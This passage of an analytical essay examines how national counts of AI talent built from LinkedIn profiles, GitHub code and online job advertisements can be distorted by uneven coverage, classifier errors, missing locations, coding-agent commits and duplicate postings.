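| Switzerland | 1.25% | 3.25 |

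Israel has the highest figure of the five by LinkedIn's measure and the lowest by interface's. The two sources define AI workers differently, and interface divides by all inhabitants, including children and pensioners. Uneven profile coverage alone would also push the figures in these directions. Where few people have profiles, LinkedIn divides by a smaller membership, which raises its figure, while interface's count misses any AI workers without profiles, which lowers its figure. Dividing both counts by the official workforce would remove the difference in bases and show how much disagreement remains.

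Pal and colleagues accept that profile data overrepresent digitally engaged white-collar workers, but argue that this bias matters less for AI professionals, who generally have the skills and equipment to maintain a profile. This is a reasonable defence for a count. If profiles cover between 80% and 95% of AI workers in every country, uneven coverage can distort the ratio between two countries' counts by at most 19%.

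When the concentration of AI workers is measured as a share of platform members, high coverage of AI workers makes the estimate worse because it raises the coverage ratio. If a platform covers half of all workers and 95% of AI workers, the measured concentration is 1.9 times its true value. High coverage of AI workers therefore supports interface's rates per inhabitant, but not LinkedIn's rates per member.

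People who could maintain a profile may also choose not to. Interface leaves out China's domestic workforce because professional networks are much less widely used there, although Chinese AI engineers have the digital skills to use them. Pal and colleagues add that countries with stronger data protection norms may have fewer public profiles, so a count could miss an engineer in Munich who values privacy.

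Revelio applies sampling weights to adjust for underrepresented roles and locations. If a quarter of nurses and half of engineers have profiles, each nurse's profile counts as four people and each engineer's as two. This can correct the mix of occupations, but if AI engineers get the same weight as other engineers, it cannot correct for their being more likely to have profiles. The 1.6 million appears to be an unweighted count of profiles, since Pal and colleagues describe them as individuals identified within the 616 million. If so, it is a minimum for the countries covered, provided the labels are right.

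### Whether France really fell

France was prominent in interface's 2024 analysis, but its ranking has since dropped significantly. Pal and colleagues link the drop to difficulty retaining talent and cite French immigration data for 2025, when visas for salaried workers fell by 15.9%.

The visa figures are weak evidence for a shrinking AI workforce. They cover salaried workers in general, and a fall in visas means fewer arrivals, not more departures. Suppose France had 60,000 AI workers and normally gained 3,000 a year through these visas. A 15.9% drop would mean 477 fewer arrivals, or 0.8% of the workforce. Visas in the "compétences et talents" category, which includes scientific fields, rose by 1.4%. The figures also miss any change in arrivals of EU citizens, who do not need a visa to work in France.

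Interface introduced its three tiers in April 2025, so an analyst should first confirm that the French ranks for both dates come from the same classifier. The analyst should then check the number of people behind each rank, because France could add AI workers and still fall in the ranking if Germany and the Netherlands added more.

If the French count did fall, the analyst could trace the people interface counted in April 2024. Some may now work abroad or have left AI work, which would be a real loss. Others may still do the same job under a title that the classifier treats differently, or may have hidden their profiles. A comparison group would help identify whether hidden profiles were the cause. If the number of French accountants in Revelio's data fell by a similar percentage, the dataset would probably have lost French profiles. If accountants held steady and France's labour force survey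 also showed a drop in software employment, the decline in AI talent would be much more credible.

### False positives in a rare group

Every comparison so far depends on accurate labels. Interface tested its classifier on 100 profiles that people had classified by hand, and its labels matched theirs on 80. The 95% margin of error on that 80% accuracy is about 8 percentage points. The larger problem is that a single accuracy figure combines two kinds of error that affect a count very differently.

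Sensitivity is the share of AI workers that a classifier labels correctly. Specificity is the share of everyone else that it correctly leaves out. Because AI workers are rare, wrongly counting even a small share of everyone else adds many people to the total. The table shows this effect in three invented countries, each with 1 million profiles, at 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

| True share of AI workers | Correctly labelled | Wrongly labelled | Observed share | Labelled people who are AI workers |
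|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4,000 | 9,950 | 1.40% | 29% |
| 1% | 8,000 | 9,900 | 1.79% | 45% |
| 2% | 16,000 | 9,800 | 2.58% | 62% |

In the first two countries, most people counted as AI workers are not AI workers, even though the classifier is right about 99% of non-AI workers. The errors also shrink the differences between countries. The third country's true share of AI workers is four times the first's, but its observed share is only 1.8 times as large. If specificity were 80%, the country with a true share of 1% would appear to have 206,000 AI workers when it actually has 10,000.

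Interface's specificity must be far higher than 80%. Mislabelling 20% of 616 million people would have produced more than 120 million AI workers, and Interface found 1.6 million. Even if all of those labels were wrong, the false positive rate would be no more than 0.26%. But a rate of 0.1% would still produce about 616,000 false positives, or 38% of the total. A test on 100 profiles is too small to detect a rate that low. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would require checking about 3,000 randomly chosen non-AI profiles and finding no errors.

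The same arithmetic applies to the boundary between tiers. If Germany truly had 75,000 people in tier 1 and 17,000 in tier 2, and the classifier put 10% of each group in the other, 7,500 people would enter tier 2 by mistake and only 1,700 would leave it, making tier 2 34% too large. Pal and colleagues argue that aggregate patterns are more reliable than individual classifications, but errors cancel out only when about as many people move in each direction. Their argument is stronger for trends, because if sensitivity and specificity stay constant, the observed change is smaller than the true one but has the same sign.

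The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this problem in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The observed share is the sum of the correct and incorrect labels:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

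For the second country in the table, the formula gives (0.0179 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0079 ÷ 0.79, or 1%, which is the correct share. An analyst could not apply the formula to interface's figures using only the 80% accuracy, because the formula requires separate values for sensitivity and specificity.

The correction is also sensitive to small errors in specificity when the group is rare. Assuming a specificity of 98.5% gives a corrected share of 0.37%, assuming 99.5% gives 1.62%, and assuming 98% gives a negative share. Measuring a specificity of 99% to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 hand-checked profiles of people outside AI, and the corrected share could still be anywhere from 0.37% to 1.62%.

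Hand-checking a random sample of the people the classifier labelled as AI workers is often more practical. The true number of AI workers is the number labelled, multiplied by the share of labels that prove correct and divided by the classifier's sensitivity. In the second country, 17,900 × 0.447 ÷ 0.80 is 10,000. Each country needs its own sample, because the share of correct labels depends on how common AI workers are. In the table, 29% of the same classifier's labels are correct in one country and 62% in another.

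### CBRE's 426,000 additional AI workers

Even a perfect classifier depends on what people write about themselves, and that can change quickly, as figures from the property company CBRE show. CBRE uses LinkedIn data to count technology workers in the United States and Canada who report AI and machine learning skills. Its *Which markets have the most Tech Talent specializing in Artificial Intelligence?* (2024) put the number at about 325,000. The 2025 edition gave 517,000 and the 2026 edition 751,000.

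CBRE also tracks total technology employment, using official US and Canadian statistics. The table combines the figures for both countries from CBRE's *Scoring Tech Talent 2025* (2025) and *Scoring Tech Talent 2026* (2026).

| | 2024 to 2025 editions | 2025 to 2026 editions |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in workers with AI skills | 192,000 (59%) | 234,000 (45%) |
| Net new technology jobs in the preceding calendar year | 130,740 | 200,060 |

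The AI count rose by more than the technology workforce did in both periods, although the periods do not match exactly. Even if every net new technology job had gone to a person with AI skills, about 61,000 of the first rise and 34,000 of the second would remain unexplained. Hiring could account for part of this remainder, because employers can cut other technology jobs while adding AI ones, and CBRE describes such restructuring in the US high-tech industry.

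Changes in how people describe themselves could account for the whole increase. By CBRE's figures, the two countries had 7.6 million technology workers in 2025, about 7.1 million of whom were not in the AI count. If 3.3% of those 7.1 million had added an AI skill to their profiles over the following year, the count would have risen by 234,000 without anyone changing jobs. Some would have learned to build AI systems, while others would have started listing something they already did.

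CBRE's explanation of the gains has changed. A footnote in *Scoring Tech Talent 2025* warned that they "do not represent new jobs, only the acquisition of AI skills", although the report also described a surge in hiring of AI specialists. CBRE's *Rapid Growth of AI-Related Jobs Strengthens Top North American Markets* (2026) attributed the increase in San Francisco and New York to both new jobs and the conversion of existing ones. It gave no separate figures for the two, and its table of workers by city is headed "AI Employment".

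City figures suggest that existing workers account for much of the growth in the count of people with AI skills. CBRE's *Companies Add Artificial Intelligence Expertise with Specialized Jobs and Skills* (2025) counted 47,245 such people in the New York area, and the 2026 figure was 67,949. That one-year gain of 20,704 is two-thirds as large as the growth of New York's entire technology workforce from 2022 to 2025. The San Francisco Bay Area gained 22,620 people with AI skills in the same year, although its technology workforce had shrunk by 23,900 from 2022 to 2025.

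In June 2025, US advertisements for AI jobs were 26% below their early-2022 peak, so relabelling and retraining probably explain much of the 59% rise in AI-skilled workers up to that point. By June 2026, advertisements were a third above their mid-2022 level, which makes new hiring a more plausible part of the latest rise in workers.

An analyst could use profile histories to estimate directly how many of the people who entered the AI count during the year were hires, by checking whether each person also changed employer or job title. Someone who started as a machine learning engineer in March is probably a hire. Someone who kept the same job and added "machine learning" to their skills could be retrained or relabelled, and the analyst would need to interview a sample of these people to tell which. Without that breakdown, CBRE's series is a reasonable measure of how many technology workers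 say they have AI skills, but a poor measure of growth in AI jobs.

### The World Bank's validation

During a three-year partnership with LinkedIn, the World Bank tested how far the company's data could inform policy. *World Bank Group-LinkedIn Data Insights* (Zhu, Fritzler and Orlowski, 2018) presents the first results and documents how measures of skills, industry employment and migration were built and validated. According to the World Bank's summary, the data covered 100 countries with at least 100,000 LinkedIn members each, 148 industries and 50,000 skill categories.

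This is the most relevant validation of LinkedIn's international data, but it doesn't establish that today's AI figures are accurate. It predates the 2019 change that brought job titles into the AI migration measure and the 2023 division of AI skills. A measure of migration or industry employment can also be accurate overall while the count of a small group within it is wrong. The validation's threshold of 100,000 members was also much looser. In a country with 50 million workers, that is 0.2% of the workforce, far below the 40% that LinkedIn now requires for its AI comparisons.

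Readers of a validation study should check whether it tested the size of the counts or only their pattern. *Monitoring Gender Gaps via LinkedIn Advertising Estimates* (2023), a study of Italy, compared gender gaps among LinkedIn users with those in official employment data. The correlation was 0.83 for an overall measure among people aged 35 to 54, and 0.91 for gaps by industry among those aged 25 to 49. These strong correlations suggest that LinkedIn can identify where women are relatively scarce. But they would be the same if every LinkedIn figure were twice as high as it should be. An analyst who wants to use a profile count as a headcount therefore needs the ratio of the platform's figure to the official one for each country.

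## Checking a count built from code repositories

Unlike professional profiles, many GitHub accounts give no location, so anyone who builds a national figure from code has to infer where most of it came from. OECD.AI uses LinkedIn for its talent figures and GitHub for its figures on AI software. Its methodological note, *GitHub data*, explains how it calculates national shares from the code.

### From topic labels to national shares

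Owners of GitHub projects can label their projects by topic. Every quarter, GitHub sends OECD.AI a list of public AI projects, selected using 439 labels that Gonzalez and colleagues identified in 2020, plus "machine learning", "deep learning" and "artificial intelligence". GitHub suggests labels automatically, but they appear only if the owner confirms them. The list is therefore likely to miss AI projects without labels, and the 439 labels predate much of the vocabulary that current projects use.

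OECD.AI then collects each project's commits, which are saved changes to its files, and looks for the country of each contributor in three steps:

1. It reads the location field in the contributor's profile, which accepts any text, and uses the mapping service Mapbox to convert the entry to a country.
2. If the field is empty or unrecognisable, it uses the contributor's email address. An address ending in .fr counts as French.
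3. If a project has no stars (followers) and no forks (copies), it assumes that the owner made every commit.

OECD.AI tested the third assumption on 10,000 projects. Of those without stars or forks, 88% had only one contributor. Where there were several contributors, 98% of the commits came from the owner's country. The assumption is reasonable, but it helps only when the owner's location can be identified.

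OECD.AI counts each project as one unit and divides it among countries according to their share of the commits. A project with one commit each from France, the United States and Pakistan adds a third of a project to each country. A student exercise with two commits therefore counts as much as a widely used machine learning library with thousands. Filtering by stars or forks removes most of the exercises, so an analyst should check whether a published chart uses such a filter. Even with a filter, the chart measures each country's share of projects rather than its share of people.

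The profile step uses the latest location available when OECD.AI collects the data. A developer who wrote code in India for five years and then moved to Canada may therefore have all of that code counted as Canadian.

### Two-thirds of contributions have no country

In 2018 OECD.AI could map 55% of contributions to a country. The share fell to 42% in 2023 and 33.1% in 2025. The note suggests that people may be slow to report their location. If so, the 2023 share should rise as more of that year's contributors add theirs. OECD.AI could check this by recalculating the 2023 share with current profiles.

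OECD.AI divides the unmapped contributions among countries in proportion to the mapped ones. This assumes that contributions without a location come from the same mix of countries as those with one, which is a version of the missing-at-random assumption. The table shows what happens when the assumption fails, using three invented countries that together make 100 contributions.

| | Country A | Country B | Country C | Total |
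|---|---|---|---|---|
| True contributions | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 |
| Share with a known location | 40% | 20% | 40% | 32% |
| Mapped contributions | 16 | 8 | 8 | 32 |
| Unmapped contributions, true origin | 24 | 32 | 12 | 68 |
| Unmapped contributions, as divided | 34 | 17 | 17 | 68 |
| Published share | 50% | 25% | 25% | 100% |

A and B contribute equally, but the published figures give A twice B's share. C contributes half as much as B, but the figures give them equal shares. Dividing up the 68 unmapped contributions in the same proportions as the 32 mapped ones makes the total look complete but leaves the shares at 50%, 25% and 25%.

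As with coverage, the error comes from differences between countries, in this case in their disclosure rates. If all three had a disclosure rate of 10%, the published shares would be correct. An analyst who knew only that A and C disclose twice as often as B could also recover the true shares by doubling B's mapped count from 8 to 16 and recalculating.

A low mapping rate leaves more room for error. Suppose a country has 25% of the mapped contributions. At the 2018 mapping rate of 55%, its true share could be anywhere from 14% to 59%, depending on how many of the unmapped contributions came from that country. At the 2025 rate, the range is 8% to 75%. The extremes are implausible, but the mapped data can't rule them out.

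The falling rate of location disclosure can also distort trends. For example, two countries might always contribute equally and both have disclosed 55% of locations in 2018. If the rate had fallen to 40% in one and 26% in the other by 2025, the average would be 33%, close to the actual rate. The published shares would have moved from 50–50 to 61–39, and the second country would seem to have lost a fifth of its share.

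### Other ways of locating developers

Wachs, Schueller and colleagues (2021), in *The Geography of Open Source Software*, located people instead of dividing up projects. They took email addresses with at least 100 commits to public GitHub projects in 2019 and 2020, and linked these to 1,124,874 accounts. They looked for a location in the GitHub profile, then in any linked Twitter account, and finally in the email address, using both university and national domains. This placed 587,852 accounts, or 52%, in a country.

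The United States had 24.6% of the located developers, followed by China (5.8%), Germany (5.6%), India (5.4%) and the United Kingdom (5.0%). The United States would still lead under most plausible differences in how often developers disclose their location, but small differences could change the order of the next four. For example, India would overtake China if its developers were just 7% less likely than Chinese ones to reveal where they live.

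Wachs and colleagues also published how many developers each step found, which shows how much the method affects the count. The table gives developers per 100,000 inhabitants, based on GitHub profiles alone and on all three steps.

| Country | Profiles only | All three steps | Share found by email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 58 | 84 | 30% |
| Canada | 51 | 59 | 12% |
| Singapore | 49 | 54 | 8% |
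| Denmark | 48 | 67 | 28% |
| United States | 39 | 44 | 10% |

Denmark ranks behind Canada and Singapore when developers are located by their profiles alone, but ahead of both when email addresses are also used. Neither ranking is clearly right. Email addresses help locate Danish developers who left their profiles blank, but they locate fewer Americans who did the same, because Americans seldom use the .us domain. OECD.AI's second step uses the same kind of evidence, so it probably favours European countries as well.

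A method that needs no disclosure avoids this problem but can introduce another. Rossi and Zacchiroli (2022), in *Geographic Diversity in Public Code Contributions*, analysed 2.2 billion commits from 160 million projects on GitHub and other sites, dating from 1971 to 2021. Each commit records the time zone set on the author's computer. For each commit author, they listed the places in that time zone, estimated how many people in each place had the author's names, and assigned the author to the world region with the highest total. When the recorded offset from universal time was zero, which is often a default setting, they used the email domain instead.

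Rossi and Zacchiroli found that contributions had become steadily more diverse, with growing shares from regions such as Central and South Asia, Africa, and Central and South America. But for commits in time zones from zero to three hours ahead of universal time, the method based on names assigned 22.7% to Africa, while the one based on email addresses assigned 2.7%. They attribute the gap to the use of European names in African countries. Eric, for example, is more common in Ghana than in France or the United Kingdom.

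The name method misplaces authors because it counts everyone with a given name, not just programmers. Suppose 3 million people in an African region and 1 million in a European one share a name, and the Europeans are ten times as likely to publish code. An author with that name is then more than three times as likely to be European as African, but the method always chooses Africa. It can also confuse ancestry with residence. In 2019 it assigned 12% of authors with email addresses at leading US organisations to Central and South America. Rossi and Zacchiroli used 12 broad regions, so their results could not rank individual countries even if every assignment were correct.

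GitHub's Innovation Graph, a public dataset that begins in 2020, counts developers by country each quarter, using the IP addresses they connect from. *The Software Complexity of Nations* (2024), which draws on the dataset, describes these addresses as considerably more reliable than self-reported locations. They can still indicate the wrong country when someone connects through a server abroad, for example with a virtual private network. GitHub's *Methodology* limits the data to public activity and to places where at least 100 developers did the activity being counted.

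The Innovation Graph breaks developers down by programming language, which is a poor guide to who works on AI. Its file on project topics is more relevant but covers far fewer countries. The Innovation Graph may be most useful for checking how often developers in each country disclose their location. An analyst could count the accounts whose profiles name a country and divide by GitHub's own count of developers there. For the three invented countries, this would show that B's developers disclose their location half as often as the others. Both counts must use the same period and activity threshold, and the check assumes that AI developers disclose their location as often as other developers in their country.

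Counts based on IP addresses also change when access to the platform changes. GitHub's *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update* shows rapid growth in Syria from late 2025, when GitHub opened more of its features to Syrians after sanctions were relaxed. Some of the new accounts may belong to people who were already programming.

### Who builds the large language model projects

A country ranking built from code repositories can depend heavily on missing locations. *Open Source LLM Development Landscape 2.0* (2025), by the Ant Open Source team at the Chinese company Ant Group, selected open-source projects for large language models using OpenRank, which scores a project's influence based on how its community collaborates. More than 360,000 GitHub accounts had taken part in the projects, but only 124,351, about a third, had a usable location. Of the contributions that could be matched to a country,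 37.4% came from the United States, 18.7% from China and 6.5% from Germany.

The American lead is much smaller by headcount. About 24% of the located developers were in the United States and 18% in China, a ratio of 1.3 to 1, compared with 2 to 1 for contributions. Headcount is the better basis for estimating talent because it counts people, but differences in how often developers give their location could more easily reverse the ranking. China would have more developers in these projects if Chinese developers were less than three-quarters as likely as Americans to give a location. It would lead in contributions only if its disclosure rate were less than half the American one. The study does not include disclosure rates, so neither possibility can be ruled out.

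Taking part in a project is also a loose definition of AI talent. The accounts had opened or joined issues, such as bug reports and feature requests, or pull requests, which propose changes to the code. Ant Open Source notes that some companies with closed products, such as the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code, keep GitHub pages mainly to collect feedback. A customer who reports a crash there leaves the same kind of record as an engineer discussing how to fix it.

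Version 2.0 appeared just over three months after the first version. It added 39 projects and dropped 60, most of them because they fell below a new minimum score, so national shares from the two versions are not comparable.

*Trends and Insights of China Open Source Ecosystem in AI Era*, by Chen and Jiang, misreports the study's results by crediting Chinese developers with over 60% of contributions to AI infrastructure projects. Ant Open Source gives that share for the United States and China combined, which fits far better with China's 18.7% of all contributions.

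### Work that never becomes public

Even a perfect method of locating contributors would miss people whose code is private. In an interview GitHub published about later research with Innovation Graph data, Johannes Wachs called the absence of proprietary software a major drawback and said it probably makes countries with a weaker open-source culture look less capable than they are. The omission is serious for a count of AI talent because companies do much of the AI work.

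Employers also differ in what they let staff publish. Google released its machine learning library TensorFlow as open source, so engineers who worked on it could build a public record. Engineers who build a bank's internal systems may have contracts that forbid publication, so a GitHub count will understate the number of AI engineers in a country where most of them work for such companies. The count can also be too high, because many contributors write open-source code in their spare time and may not work in AI.

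A count built from code repositories may understate Israel's AI talent. Israel has the highest AI talent concentration in LinkedIn's data, but it ranked only 21st in Wachs and colleagues' count of open-source developers on GitHub per inhabitant, with 27 per 100,000. Secretive employers could explain the difference, but so could LinkedIn's incomplete coverage of Israeli workers or the GitHub count's scope and date, since it covers all software and dates from 2021.

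In Zeki's data, South Korea has fewer AI authors and inventors per inhabitant than Italy. A general reluctance among Korean engineers to publish code is an unlikely explanation, because Wachs and colleagues found 21 open-source developers per 100,000 inhabitants in South Korea and 12 in Italy. Either few of Korea's open-source developers work on AI, or Zeki's method misses many who do.

Some public code is on other sites, including GitLab, Bitbucket and, in China, Gitee. Wachs and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out these sites may bias their results. Rossi and Zacchiroli's archive includes several of them, which is an advantage of starting from an archive of code instead of one company's accounts.

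### Commits written by AI agents

A commit used to be reasonable evidence that a person had written something. Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and submit code with little supervision, have weakened that evidence since they came into wide use in 2025. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) examined 128,018 GitHub projects and found traces of agents in 22% to 29% of them by February 2026. The same team's *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) had put the range at 15% to 19% in mid-October 2025.

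These figures depend on agents leaving visible traces, such as committing under their own identity or appearing as co-authors of a person's commit. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found that agents had written almost all the code in a large proportion of the new projects it sampled, and that much agent activity went undetected.

Agents' share of activity depends on whether one counts commits or pull requests. In the projects it scanned for those months, *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) attributed 6.7% of commits, excluding those by ordinary bots, to AI in March 2026, up from 1.6% in December 2025. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports GitHub figures showing that agents started 17% of pull requests in March and more than 40% in September. GitHub's activity totals generally include private projects,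 and the company may recognise agents that outside researchers cannot. Its figures are probably more accurate for pull requests, but they do not measure the share of commits.

Agents distort national comparisons when developers in some countries use them more. Healthcare Economist's *AI Economics* (2025) summarises research by Daniotti and colleagues, who trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions. At the end of 2024, AI wrote an estimated 30.1% of such functions in the United States, 24.3% in Germany, 21.6% in India and 11.7% in China. If AI wrote the same shares of commits, and these came on top of what people would have written anyway, AI would raise American activity by 43% and Chinese activity by 13%, overstating the ratio of American to Chinese activity by 26%. The true distortion is smaller if AI code partly replaced human code, and may be larger now that agents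 are much more common.

OECD.AI counts each project as one unit however many commits it contains, which limits the effect of extra commits from coding agents. But agents can still change how that unit is divided among countries. Suppose developers in France, the United States and Pakistan each make 10 commits to a project, and the American's agent adds 30 more under the American's name. The American share rises from 33% to 67%, although the same three people are involved. Agents also make it easier to start new projects, each of which adds a unit. When an agent commits under its own identity, OECD.AI is unlikely to find a country for it, which may help explain why the mapping rate fell after 2023. Agents cannot explain the earlier fall from 55% to 42%, since they appeared only in 2024.

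Rankings based on raw commits are more exposed to distortion. *Software Collaboration Hits 5 Billion GitHub Commits*, from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, counts close to 5 billion commits worldwide in 2025, nearly a quarter of them from the United States, with India second. The total grew about 19% a year on average from 2019. But according to EconoTimes, GitHub recorded 7.38 billion commits in September 2026 alone, more than five times the figure for September 2025. That increase is far too large to be explained by growth in the number of programmers, yet a country whose share of commits rises from 4% to 5% over the same period could easily appear to have gained talent.

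Changes in what GitHub counts can exaggerate the growth further. GitHub's annual review, *Octoverse*, reported nearly 1 billion commits for 2025, while the 2026 edition reports 34.3 billion for the year to September. Those totals imply more than thirtyfold growth, several times the increase from September 2025 to September 2026, so the two editions evidently count different things.

Removing automated accounts was once a minor task, and Rossi and Zacchiroli found that excluding the bots they identified among the top committers left their global trends unchanged. Prabhakar and Kumar (2023) warned in *Report on standardized GitHub metrics for international development, public policy, and economics* that bots are hard to identify. Agents that work through a person's account are even harder to detect. An analyst can at least publish the national shares with and without detected agent commits.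 If a country's rank differs between the two, the ranking is too unreliable to use.

Counting people instead of commits is a stronger safeguard. In the three-person project, each country would keep its third no matter how much code the agent wrote. But a headcount with an activity threshold can still be distorted. Wachs and colleagues required 100 commits in two years, which was a sign of regular work in 2020, but a beginner with an agent might now reach that in a few days. Lowering the threshold to one commit would remove the advantage of using an agent, but it would also count anyone who has published a single chatbot built by one.

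## Checking a count built from job advertisements

A count of job advertisements measures demand for AI workers over a period, not the number of AI workers. The AI Index uses data from the aggregator Lightcast to report the share of each country's online job advertisements that ask for AI skills. Among the places that Stanford HAI charts for 2025, the share ranged from 4.69% in Singapore to 0.38% in Croatia.

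### From advertisement to data point

According to Lightcast's *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology*, the company collects advertisements using programs that regularly visit job boards and company websites, and that have drawn on more than 220,000 sources over the years. When Cedefop, the EU agency for vocational training, built a similar collection, it found that some websites block such programs. These gaps matter more for AI than for most work, because a few employers place most of the advertisements. Indeed's *Beyond the Headlines* reports that 1% of companies account for 90% of AI-related advertisements on the job site. If one employer places a fifth of a small country's AI advertisements and blocks the programs, the AI count falls by 20% while the total number of advertisements barely changes.

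Lightcast then removes duplicates, which make up as much as 80% of what it collects. It skips advertisements it has already taken from the same site. It also counts advertisements on different sites as one if the job title, company and location match within 60 days. By Lightcast's estimate, a job that an employer advertises on different sites all year would count six times. An AI specialist's job that takes five months to fill could therefore count three times, while a driver's job that takes a week would count once.

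The matching rule can also merge separate jobs. Lightcast simplifies titles, so "Data Science Manager, Messenger" becomes "Data Science Manager". If a company wants two such managers for different teams in the same city and advertises the posts on different sites, the rule may count them as one job. Small errors at this stage have large effects on the count because the rule removes most advertisements. Suppose 80 of every 100 collected advertisements are duplicates and the rule removes only 75. The count is then 25 instead of 20, which is 25% too high.

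Each remaining advertisement needs a location, an occupation and a sector. When an advertisement names several cities, Lightcast records only the first, so a job open to people in Dublin, Lisbon or Warsaw counts as Irish. Lightcast assigns occupations using rules its staff wrote, and uses a machine learning model when no rule fits. Sectors are harder to assign because advertisements rarely state the employer's official industry code. If a bank recruits a machine learning engineer through an agency, the job may be counted in the agency's industry.

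Software also searches the text for skills and finds an average of about 13 per advertisement. It uses the surrounding words to decide, for example, whether "AWS" means Amazon Web Services or the American Welding Society. The AI Index counts any advertisement with at least one AI skill. Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026), which republishes the series, notes that Lightcast updates the list of skills every year and includes areas such as AI ethics and governance. The list has more than 400 skills, according to Magrini's *Emerging skills in AI jobs*.

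Every month Lightcast reclassifies all its past advertisements with the latest version of its software. When it added "Generative AI Agents" as a skill in January 2025, it could also find the skill in older advertisements. This keeps the years within one release consistent, but a figure that an analyst downloaded last year may differ from the same figure today.

### What the benchmark studies found

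Researchers can test advertisement data against surveys in which employers report their vacancies or workers report new jobs. Tsvetkova, D'Amico and colleagues (2024), in *How well do online job postings match national sources*, tested Lightcast's data for Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States this way for the OECD. They compared how advertisements and official vacancies were spread across large regions, sectors and occupations. The two distributions matched considerably better by region than by sector or occupation.

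That finding does little to support an estimate of AI demand, which depends on whether the data contain the right proportions of occupations such as engineers, nurses and drivers. A dataset could have the right number of advertisements in every region and still have twice as many as it should for software engineers.

Vermeulen and Gutierrez Amaros (2024), in *How well do online job postings match national sources in European countries*, made the same three comparisons for ten countries: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Portugal, Romania, Spain and Sweden. They used data for 2019 to 2022 and records from employment agencies as well as statistical offices. Together, the two OECD papers cover 14 countries, but not Singapore, Hong Kong or Luxembourg, which have the three highest AI shares in the 2026 AI Index.

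In Cedefop's *Assessing the representativeness of online job advertisements*, Napierala, Kvetan and Branka (2022) compared advertisements from EU countries in the last quarter of 2020 with the job vacancy survey and the labour force survey. The labour force survey does not record vacancies, so they used people who had started or changed jobs in the previous three months instead. They judged the share of advertisements for a group, such as an occupation, correct if it fell within the survey's 95% confidence interval.

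Highly skilled occupations were overrepresented in the advertisements in every country except Estonia, and less skilled occupations were underrepresented. Capital and industrial regions also tended to be overrepresented, as did professional services and finance in most countries. All of these errors would raise the measured AI share. In the United States, for example, 6.5% of advertisements in professional, scientific and technical services and 5.3% in finance and insurance listed AI skills in 2025, compared with 2.6% overall.

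Part of the disagreement comes from the surveys. Some countries count vacancies on a single day of the quarter and others take a three-month average, and low response rates weaken both kinds of survey. Napierala and colleagues concluded that neither the surveys nor the advertisements could give a precise number of vacancies. Their occupational groups were also so broad that AI engineers were grouped with teachers, doctors and lawyers. A correct share for that group would not show that the share for AI was correct.

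Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of Indeed, assessed its own company's data more favourably. Its economists compared the site's advertisements in eight countries from 2018 to 2022 with official vacancies by sector and with new hires by occupation. The correlation between occupations' shares of advertisements and their shares of new hires was between 0.72 and 0.86 in the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany and the Netherlands. It was 0.65 in Italy and 0.53 in Spain, where retail and software development made up an unusually large share of the advertisements.

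Indeed's sector errors differ from Cedefop's. Finance tended to have too few advertisements on Indeed and too many in Cedefop's collection, so a correction that works for one supplier may make another's data worse.

The closest benchmark to AI work covers computer and mathematical jobs in the United States. LMI Institute's *Understanding How to Use Job Postings Better in Predicting Hiring Activity* describes a study by the economist Marissa Hashizume, who compared 11.5 million advertisements that expired in 2025 with the job changes that workers reported in a national household survey. Computer and mathematical jobs made up 7% of the advertisements but 4% of the job changes. Employers often advertise one remote software job in many states, which may explain much of the gap. Construction jobs made up 2% of the advertisements but 6% of the job changes, since many builders find work through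 unions, subcontractors and personal contacts.

### How 1% becomes 1.9%

Suppose a country has 100,000 vacancies, of which 1,000 are for AI jobs. Employers advertise 95% of the AI vacancies online, but only 50% of all vacancies. An aggregator that collected every online advertisement would find 950 AI jobs among 50,000 and publish an AI share of 1.9%, when the true share is 1%. The published share is 1.9 times the true share because the coverage ratio from the concentration formula, applied here to vacancies instead of people, is 95 ÷ 50.

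As with countries A and B, the result depends on how well the data cover the rest of the economy. If employers advertised 80% of all vacancies online, the same 950 AI advertisements would make up only 1.19% of online advertisements.

The American study gives a similar ratio for real jobs, 1.75 (7% divided by 4%). If Lightcast's data over-represented advertisements for AI skills to the same degree, the AI Index's US share of 2.56% would fall to about 1.5%. This estimate is rough because the study used a different collection of advertisements and many jobs that mention AI are outside computing.

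The 95% in the example could also be too high. Napierala and colleagues point out that leading technology companies may not advertise some vacancies because enough people apply anyway. In a country with several such companies, the published share could even be too low.

### Reading the 2026 ranking

AI jobs make up 4.69% of online job advertisements in Singapore, 1.8 times the American share. The true shares of vacancies would be equal if employers in both countries advertised 95% of AI vacancies online, but advertised 45% of all vacancies online in Singapore and 82% in the United States. *The Accuracy of Lightcast Data in APAC* (Marques, 2023), Lightcast's check of its own data, gives some reason to expect a difference in that direction. It found that professionals were the most over-represented occupation in Singapore. The correlation between Lightcast's occupational mix and the official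 one was 0.81 in Singapore, compared with 0.97 in Australia.

Singapore's lead over France (0.99%) is much safer. Even if every French vacancy were online, uneven advertising could explain the whole gap only if about a fifth of Singapore's vacancies were online. Canada, Poland, the United Arab Emirates and Sweden are all between 2.77% and 3.00%, so an 8% difference in how much employers advertise online could change their order.

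The leaders, Singapore, Hong Kong and Luxembourg, are small and have large financial sectors, whereas the figures for the United States or France include farming regions and small towns. Washington, D.C., had an AI share of 6.18% in 2025, and California had 4.26%. This difference is real and not a form of selection bias, but comparing Singapore with cities would better show whether it is ahead of other business centres.

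Spain ranks fourth, at 3.31%, ahead of the United States. That order would reverse if AI vacancies were equally well covered in both countries but employers advertised 60% of all vacancies online in Spain and at least 78% in the United States. Indeed's advertisements match Spanish hiring only weakly, which is a reason for caution, although Lightcast's data may have different faults. Spain's figure also rose very quickly between editions of the AI Index, and a change in software may explain part of that rise.

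### Keyword lists in several languages

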